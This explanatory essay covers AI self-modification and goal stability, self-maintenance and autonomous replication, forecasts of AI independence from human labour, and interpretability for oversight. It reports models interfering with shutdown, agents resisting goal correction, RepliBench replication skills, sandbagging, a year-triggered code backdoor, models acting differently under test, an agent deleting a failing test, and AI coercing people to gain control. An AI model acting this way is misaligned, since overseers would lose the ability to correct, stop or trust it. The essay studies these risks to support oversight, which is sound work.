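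*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* takes a third approach, offering two new logics for knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the principles in the argument above, or restrict the sentences to which they apply. An agent that used one would have to give up some inference that seems reasonable.

Probabilistic reasoning is the most promising way around this problem, since real decisions rarely rest on proof. If □φ means "the agent is at least 99% confident in φ", axiom K fails, because an agent that is 99% confident in A and 99% confident that A implies B may be only 98% confident in B. Löb's argument then no longer works. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

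A probabilistic agent also has to reason about its own probabilities, which can produce paradoxes. Christiano and others proposed a scheme in 2013 in which a system can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Demski and colleagues note that no feasible computation could carry out this scheme.

Their own results concern agents that use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a plan that specifies a response to every possible observation. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, it never has a reason to rewrite itself, because a plan that produces the same behaviour without self-modification does just as well. But this hardly involves trust, since the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do, and a powerful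 system could not plan that way.

In the more realistic version, the agent makes one decision at a time and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs five assumptions. One is that each modification changes only one response in one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

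Demski and colleagues hope to do better with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before having time to prove or refute them. Under this theory, a reasoner is rational if nobody with limited computing power can win unlimited money by betting against it. This suits an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, but the agent's early beliefs may be almost anything. At any moment, it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a complete description of its own beliefs is longer than any of them. Demski and colleagues sketch repairs and conjecture that these will allow more realistic theorems about trust. They have not proved any such theorems, and they expect that even those would be "woefully unrealistic".

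The Löbian obstacle therefore rules out only a certain kind of certainty, and people manage without that certainty about their own reasoning too. MIRI thinks it unlikely that real systems will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. But without certainty, small risks of error add up over many generations. If each change has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, the probability that 1,000 changes in a row are all sound is only about 37%. The risk is much lower if the system can detect and undo its bad changes, but it may be higher if those changes also damage the system's ability to detect them.

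### Would it want to keep its goals?

So far the question has been whether a system can know what its successor will do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) assume that an agent does know, and ask what it would choose. At every step, their agent picks both an action in the world and the policy or goal that will govern its next step. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make any modification at any time.

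In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and the researchers compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its actions from | Effect of being able to modify itself | Main danger |
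|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or future policy | It changes its goal to one that is always satisfied | It may care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | It is indifferent | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | It avoids changes that harm its present goal | It resists correction |

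Suppose that a reward k steps in the future counts for 0.9^k of its face value. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 per step under its current goal then values its future at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With the new goal, every step would score 1, for a total of 10, so the hedonistic agent types the command. The realistic agent instead estimates how much chess reward its future self would earn. A future self that is satisfied by any move might average only 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. This is less than 6, so the realistic agent keeps its current goal.

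Everitt and colleagues prove the general result one step at a time. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will not select a next version that does worse by the original goal. The next version therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent may still modify itself harmlessly, for example to compute faster. This supports Omohundro's claim that agents tend to protect their goals, but only for agents that foresee the effects of their changes and judge them by their present goals.

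A realistic agent can still be unsafe. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to replace that goal. It may also switch off a process meant to teach it what people want, because learning could lead it away from its present goal. And although it won't alter its goal, the proof doesn't rule out that it will alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, but the Vingean principle puts that knowledge in doubt. A realistic agent would refuse a change it knew would corrupt its goal, though it could accept the same change by mistake.

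### How well language models can judge their own changes

Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that a program can obtain and work on a complete description of itself without circularity. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that runs a simulated copy of itself and uses the result to decide how to change itself, and they prove that this program is equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine.

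They suggest that there is an "introspection threshold", by analogy with von Neumann's threshold for machines that build other machines. Below it, improvement may remain partial, depend on outside help or turn into decline. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", since the evidence doesn't show that these models have full access to their own parameters or full authority to change them. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and can't express it as a number, because nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity. A system can make useful changes without reaching the threshold, since the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its harness without any access to its model's weights.

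Even a system that could inspect itself completely might not be able to tell whether a change was good. Zhang and colleagues prove that whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every program and every change. Some changes can still be proved to be improvements, as in a Gödel machine. Simulation is also limited, because to simulate a cleverer successor in full, a system would have to do all of the successor's thinking, which may take longer than running it.

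Zhang and colleagues cite Huang and others (2024), who found that language models could not correct their own reasoning errors without reliable outside feedback, and often did worse after revising an answer. In other experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, models failed to correct mistakes even when told where the mistakes were. Most of these models are now old, and later ones may well do better. But the results are a reason to keep an outside check on a system's judgement of its own changes until new experiments show that it can do without one.

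Drift can also happen across generations without any system judging anything. In model collapse, successive models train on text that earlier models wrote, and their output gradually loses variety. According to Zhang and colleagues, even a small fraction of model-written text can cause this, and it would affect a system that understood itself perfectly. The experiments measure the quality and range of models' output, not safety, but they show how a property can disappear even when no single change seems to remove it.

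*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested safety more directly by letting agents change their model, memory, tools or workflow and comparing their behaviour before and after. Agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and they sometimes introduced security flaws when they made or reused tools. This happened even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models at the time. A customer-service agent, for instance, might note that refunds led to high ratings, and then start offering refunds to people who had only asked a question. A misleading record of what had worked could make the agent behave worse even if its goals stayed the same.

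### Do goals persist, and could anyone tell?

An agent that has an explicit goal, and that chooses and understands its own modifications, would tend to keep that goal. Present language models fit this description poorly. SEAL, the MIT system, writes material for its own retraining, but a fixed scoring rule, rather than the model's present goals, determines whether the result is accepted. Similarly, no version of ChatGPT decided that its successors should talk more about goblins. The argument for goal preservation will become more relevant if companies let models approve their own training. For now, there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a model's goals, if it has any, to survive repeated modification, and the experiments on memory and tools are some evidence that safe behaviour may not survive it either.

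Whether anyone could detect a change in a system's goals is a separate question from whether those goals are stable, since even a stable goal may be impossible to verify. Without proofs, overseers mostly have to rely on tests of behaviour. If an agent passes 1,000 independent safety tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 failures over a million similar tasks. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

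The tests may also have to change. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated and that human evaluation can't keep pace with a self-improving system, so they want automatic evaluation that adapts as the system develops. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a recent design in Zhang and colleagues' review, develops its evaluators and agents together, in limited periods meant to keep the scoring stable. This makes it harder for agents to outgrow the tests, but a rising score may then reflect a change in the evaluator. A team can guard against this by keeping an old version of the system and an old set of tests where the new version can't edit them, and running both versions on those tests after every change. The comparison will reveal drift only in what the old tests cover, which becomes a smaller part of the system's work as it learns to do new things.

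## How a machine could keep running without people

Even a system that could verify every change to its own code would stop if its power failed and nobody restored it. Self-maintenance comes in three degrees, each requiring the system to manage more of the world than the last. The first is software upkeep, in which the system finds and repairs faults in its own programs. In the second, it also obtains the computing power it runs on and the money to pay for it. The third is physical self-sufficiency, in which it also sustains the power stations, chip factories, mines and repair crews that its computing power depends on. Without physical self-sufficiency, a system still depends on people, however well it manages its software and finances.

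### Software upkeep

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems, some with tens of millions of lines of code, were becoming too complex for people to manage. Two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a remedy: systems that manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious thought. In their design, each component has a manager, a program that repeats four steps:

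1. **Monitor:** it collects measurements and logs from the component.
2. **Analyse:** it compares them with what the component should be doing and looks for the cause of any difference.
3. **Plan:** it chooses a change that should correct the problem.
4. **Execute:** it makes the change, then goes back to monitoring.

All four steps use shared knowledge, such as which components depend on which. Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system returns to its old version. A sound module can produce wrong output if it receives bad data from a faulty one, so a diagnostic program uses the logs and the known dependencies to infer which of the three is at fault. It sends its findings to a human developer, who repairs the module.

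This system could detect, diagnose and undo a fault, but it could not write a new repair. If no known patch matched the diagnosis, it had to alert a programmer. Coding agents with access to a system's logs and code can now detect and diagnose many faults, then write and test a repair, though companies often have an engineer approve the result. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of mid-2025 completed over 40% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, compared with under 5% in late 2023. In a data centre, software can move work away from a failed machine, but a technician still has to replace the machine.

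A repair loop restores whatever its instructions define as healthy, which is not always what people want. Suppose an operator stops a billing program because it is overcharging customers, but leaves the program's management software running. That software detects that the program is down and restarts it. It does so because of its instructions, not a desire to keep the program running, and the operator can prevent the restart by changing those instructions first. But designers have to include authorised stops in the software's definition of correct operation.

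### Computing power and money

Even a program that can repair itself stops if its owner switches off the computer or nobody pays the bill. Safety researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to escape this dependence on one owner. A system with this ability could acquire money and computers, install copies of itself, and adapt to changes such as a service it relied on closing its account.

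Copying itself would not be enough, because each copy would also have to pay its way. Suppose that a copy earns r a month, costs c to run and costs s to set up, and that all the surplus goes into new copies. The population then grows each month by a fraction

(r − c)/s.

If each copy earns $1,200 a month, costs $1,000 a month to run and $500 to set up, and spends its profit on new copies, the population grows by 40% a month. If earnings fall to $900, every copy loses money. Earnings might well fall as the population grows, since thousands of copies offering the same service would push down its price.

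The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These results are more than a year old, so current models probably score higher.

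RepliBench tests skills separately rather than testing the whole process of replication. If a model lacks a skill that replication requires, it probably cannot replicate on its own. However, the UK AI Security Institute warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. A real attempt would have to succeed at several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. For instance, if a model had one try at each of four stages, and an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would have only a 13% chance of completing all four. Repeated attempts would improve those odds but also give people more opportunities to notice.

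A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. The Institute confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for cases of models reasoning about underperforming without being told to, and found none. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed underperformance they didn't mention.

A system that provides for itself also has to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. This fits Sienicki and Sienicki's comparison, in which an unfinished task can make continuing worth more than accepting interruption. Training may have taught the models to remove obstacles to finishing a task,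 much as the billing program's manager restarts whatever has stopped, so the result does not establish that they wish to survive. Interfering with software also gives no protection against someone who disconnects the power.

A system with copies in several data centres would be harder to switch off than a system in only one. But each data centre needs electricity, spare parts and staff, so a system that had escaped its owner would still depend on many other people.

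### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Hardware wears out, so a machine that is meant to last must be more reliable than its parts. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a circuit that gives the right answer even though any part of it may fail. His solution was redundancy. In its simplest form, which the engineer R. E. Lyons traces back to him, three identical modules do the same calculation and a voting circuit passes on the majority's answer. If each module is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

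3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so the group is more than thirty times as reliable as one module. The voting circuit can also fail, but a designer can duplicate that too. In a presentation on von Neumann's lectures, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the general result that enough redundancy drives the probability of error towards zero. This holds only if the components are fairly reliable to begin with and do not all fail together, as they would in a power cut.

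Redundancy can hide a failure, but it does not repair the failed part. Suppose three computers vote on each result, and each fails at random, with an average life of ten years. The chance that the arrangement fails in the first year is about 2.5%, compared with 9.5% for a single computer. But if nobody replaces failed machines, the arrangement lasts only 8.3 years on average, less than a single computer, because it stops working properly when the second machine fails. Stored information also decays during a computation and "must be actively maintained" (Gács, 1986).

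*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine avoids a common objection, that such a machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on for ever. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and reads its instructions from a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies the tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on.

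The machine uses the tape first as instructions and then as something to copy, so the tape has to describe only the machine, not itself. Von Neumann proved that self-reproduction is possible in a more abstract version, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states. Neither version requires the machine to understand what it is doing, so a machine could copy itself without the introspection that Zhang and colleagues consider necessary for sustained self-improvement. Freitas and Zachary (1981) also mention later designs in which two halves of a machine inspect and rebuild each other, which would be useful for repair.

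### Closure

Von Neumann's machine is given finished parts, which is a large advantage over any real machine. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied a factory that would have to make its own. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would mine the soil, grow, and eventually build more factories like itself.

The team's central problem was closure, a system's ability to supply everything it needs to reproduce itself. Closure covers matter, energy and information, where information includes the ability to control the whole process. The system also has to produce enough of each part, and quickly enough. A factory that makes ball bearings only half as fast as it wears them out will eventually stop.

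A machine added to make a missing part, such as a bearing, has parts of its own that the system may also be unable to make. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. If the average is a and the design starts with n parts, the full list has n/(1 − a) parts, but the list never ends if a reaches 1. A design with 1,000 parts grows to 5,000 if a = 0.8 and to 20,000 if a = 0.95.

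The team also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. The team's design used 18 chemical elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach complete closure. A design using the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. But in both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to bring the last 5–10% from Earth. These imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", include light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

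This compromise would be sensible for a lunar factory, but it would leave an AI system dependent on others for the chips it runs on. Closure by mass can therefore be misleading, because a factory could produce 95% of its own mass and still be unable to make a single processor. An AI system on Earth would have some advantages over the lunar factory, since mines, power stations and chip factories already exist. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the industrial economy can already make all of its own machines. But people operate it, and the team did not know how small a self-sustaining machine economy could be.

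### When could AI do without human labour?

In an essay from early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a milestone that amounts to full closure for AI. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

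Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations by operating robots but people still did the work, the AI would not be self-sufficient. She doubts this gap would last more than a couple of years, because companies in the AI industry are already automating their own work as fast as they can.

Cotra and Lee debate this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. According to Cotra, Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about machinery.

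#### Robot bodies and repairs

Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She suspects they are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. A person can pick up an egg without crushing it because the hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderates the debate, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for the limits of cameras.

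Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more concerned about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot is not much use to a business if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

The number of robots alone might not delay self-sufficiency for very long. If manufacturers made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. Lee agrees that such a trend would be fairly predictable once it had started, but it would not solve the repair problem. Suppose robots spend a fraction f of their working time repairing and replacing one another. To do the work of W robots that needed no repair, the population would need

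W/(1 − f)

robots. If repairs take a fifth of their time, they need 25% more robots, and if repairs take nine-tenths, they need ten times as many. If f reaches 1, the robots can do nothing but repair one another, however many there are.

A population of AI systems without people would need only robots that did more work than their upkeep required, even if the robots cost more than human workers. But companies would have to build most of those robots first, and companies compare a robot's price with a worker's wages.

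Lee's main evidence comes from robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he believes the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but it will take years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. These cases are good evidence that useful robots spread slowly today, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI is far better at engineering than people, and Cotra's forecast assumes large increases in intelligence.

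#### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to combine specialised robots with people, because it is often cheaper to hire someone to carry a box of parts to a robot than to build a robot that can fetch the box. Freitas and Zachary described an early example, a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced in 1980, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", with a supervisory staff of 100.

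Even if robots do almost all the physical work in an economy, the small share left over can still occupy many people. Suppose future AI systems need the physical labour of 10 million full-time workers, and robots do 99% of it. The remaining 1% is still full-time work for 100,000 people. To reduce that number to 1,000, robots would have to do 99.99%. Lee says it proved very hard to predict how long Waymo would take to go from handling 99% of driving situations to handling 99.99%.

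The number of people needed is higher if the remaining tasks are scattered. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, the person has to be in Chile. Suppose the work is spread over 50,000 sites, and each needs someone there at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week would take at least 4.2 people per site working 40 hours each, or 210,000 people in total. Many would have little to do most of the time. Specialised skills would raise the number further, since someone who can repair a telephone line may not be able to repair a turbine.

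The market might therefore bring AI close to self-sufficiency but not all the way, since replacing the last few workers at a site may cost more than their wages. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots could close the gap. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because they trained on very broad material. If robots learn in the same way, many of the remaining physical tasks could be automated at around the same time. If companies instead need a separate machine for each task, Lee's slower forecast looks much more plausible.

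#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Robots would also need to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is tacit, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI builders can also lose tacit knowledge about their own systems.

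Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any such disappearance, since automating the work of skilled technicians would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI might also become good enough at learning that it could recover the missing knowledge from textbooks and experiments, doing each job badly at first and then improving.

Her first reply depends on automation being profitable enough. Collier suggests it would be, because a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States. Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can supply. Lee replies that the routine work in these factories is probably automated already, and that the hard part is the expertise. The profit motive is also weaker for many of the industry's suppliers, although a missing chemical or spare part could stop a chip factory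 too. The second reply does not depend on profit, but it would require a much more capable AI with enough time to learn before the existing equipment failed.

#### Routes that need no robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and laboratory machines to develop very small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would be more like bacteria than factories, and might use abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. If they worked, they could avoid most of the problems of doing manual work, supplying spare parts and mining at scattered sites.

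Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks it could take decades to develop. He compares the problem with flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building one that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for this route. Bacteria show that small self-copying systems are possible, but not that an AI could design useful ones quickly. Whether it could depends partly on how far research can proceed by thought alone, which people also dispute when they debate an intelligence explosion.

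Both forecasts are personal judgements, not the results of a detailed model of the industries involved. For the route through robots, Lee's longer estimate has better support, because it is based on how slowly working robots have spread so far. Cotra's shorter estimate depends more on AI becoming intelligent enough to speed this up. Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost, how often they break down, and whether their hands improve.

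*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and suggests that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. This adds little to Lee's case because the paper's difficulty ratings came from asking chatbots.

### Dependence as a check on AI

As long as AI systems need human labour, any system that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Yamakawa argues that this dependence gives people bargaining power, and that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep that power. He also sees a risk in delay, because an AI system designed to preserve itself could come into conflict with the people holding it back.

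An AI's need for human labour is a limited check on it even now. It deters only a system whose goals require it to keep running, and a system that could complete its goal in a week would lose nothing if it stopped running after a month. The check also depends on people being able to withdraw their labour. The workers who supply a data centre with electricity also supply hospitals and homes, so they could not easily stop work just to shut down the AI.

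Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world, and keep it, while still depending on people for essential physical work. The systems might persuade, pay or coerce people to do that work, perhaps while using their labour to build the robots that would replace them.

For this reason, Cotra proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people a population of AI systems needs and how skilled those people must be. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. At a later stage, AI might need only people without special training, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks AI would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

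Millions of people are much harder to control than a few thousand. Millions of workers in many countries have different employers, governments and loyalties, and some would probably refuse to cooperate. A group of 1,000 could be small enough to coerce, or to recruit from people who sided with the AI. Experts can stop a job by refusing to do it when few others know how, but an AI that can talk anyone through the job can replace them.

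It may be hard to tell how far the check has weakened. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. Companies are unlikely to test this by removing all their workers. She suggests mapping the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and tracking how many people it could lose before the AI systems stopped working.

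## What it means to understand an AI system

As long as AI systems depend on human labour, people could refuse to keep a dangerous one running, but only if they noticed the danger. Whether they would notice depends on how well they understand the system, and "understanding" can mean four things. Design knowledge means knowing how the makers built a system and why they made each choice. Explanatory knowledge means knowing which internal processes make the system behave as it does. The other two are the ability to predict what a system will do and the ability to change its behaviour reliably, without side effects. Different oversight tasks need different kinds of understanding.

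### One refusal, four people

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock. An engineer who helped train it knows that training rewarded it for refusing requests that might help burglars. She may still not know what happens inside the model when it processes the request, whether it would also refuse a trainee locksmith, or how to make it help the trainee without helping burglars.

A researcher elsewhere has a copy of the model's weights but no records of its training. He finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when a request looks harmful, and when he suppresses the pattern, the model answers a request it had refused. He can explain the refusal, but he doesn't know why the developers wanted it or which other requests produce the same pattern. If he suppressed the pattern permanently, the model might also start helping people who want to poison someone.

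A regular user has tried hundreds of wordings and can usually tell which ones the model will refuse. She knows nothing about its training or its internal workings, and she can't change either. An administrator has a setting that makes the model stricter. He can use it reliably without knowing how it works or which requests the model will now refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar control in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, which was trained so that OpenAI can make it refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

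The four kinds are not completely independent. The administrator can at least predict that his setting will lead to more refusals, and a good explanation should help with both prediction and control. But success at one kind is weak evidence of success at another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it.

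Experiments also show that researchers can explain a model's behaviour without being able to predict it, and vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with public weights in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In a task about security flaws, they found evidence of an internal representation that influenced the models' behaviour. But a monitor, a program that judges a model's reasoning, did no better than always giving the most common verdict, even when it had the reference answer. In a second task, the models received hints that appealed to an authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

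### How well developers know and control their models

Developers know a lot about the design of leading models, including their architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers). As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

Outsiders know much less. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra used a new architecture, the looped transformer. A month later, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) still described this as speculation.

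Developers can also change a model's general tendencies. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Precise changes are harder. In OpenAI's goblin case, for example, a reward meant for one personality also affected the others.

Confirming that an unwanted behaviour has gone is harder still. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, probably because the model behaved well when the 2024 date was absent, which left nothing to correct. One form of training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

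In follow-up work, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the trigger was active. It scored over 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. People could therefore use the probe to predict the bad behaviour, even though the standard methods had failed to remove that behaviour.

### How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability researchers use many methods, but a typical investigation goes roughly like this:

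1. They run text through the model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer produces along the way.
2. Because most neurons do several jobs at once, they train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features", chosen from a list of perhaps millions.
3. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common. A language model often does this.
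4. They suppress, strengthen or swap the feature, and check whether the model's output changes as the description implies it should.
5. They trace how features in earlier layers influence those in later ones. The resulting diagram is called a circuit.

The fourth step matters most because a model can contain information it never uses. For instance, a probe might find a town's population in the activations while the model answers a question about the town's mayor.

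One of the leading results of 2026 comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which shows what words a model is disposed to say, now or later, at any point in its processing. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same or a later point in the text. J therefore measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects the end. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects the model's general tendencies instead of the details of one prompt. To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by J and convert the result into a score for each word, as the model itself does at its last layer.

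For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that each needed an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as intended in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

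The model seems to use the representations that the lens picks out for some tasks and not others. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain makes some information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

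The researchers also used this explanation to change behaviour. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation might affect how it reasons in others. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the invention as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the representations of 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test, suppression reversed only part of the improvement.

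This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the models really use. But it finds only some of what they use:

- It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.
- It gives a list of concepts without showing how they relate to one another.
- Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, especially in the first third of the network.
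- Well-practised behaviour can bypass these representations altogether, as the Spanish writing did. A harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it enough.

For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these representations would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. They also mainly studied Anthropic's models from 2025, which are no longer its most capable.

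The field as a whole has similar gaps. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the most detailed methods can require too much computing to be practical for leading models. Many methods also study a simpler stand-in for the model, such as the second network in the list of steps above. The model may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in. In late 2026, researchers can therefore explain some behaviours of leading models in fair detail, but nobody can give a complete account of any such model.

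### Predicting behaviour from tests and written reasoning

Developers predict a model's behaviour mainly by testing it. This works reasonably well when the real task resembles the tests, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons why good scores can mislead. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. During some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens. Suppressing the representations of these words could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had not revealed.

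Reading a model's chain of thought can help predict what it will do next. For example, an agent that can't get its code to pass a test may write that it will delete the test, and a monitor that reads this can block the deletion. People can use this method without knowing how the model works internally, and they can read the evidence themselves. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile".

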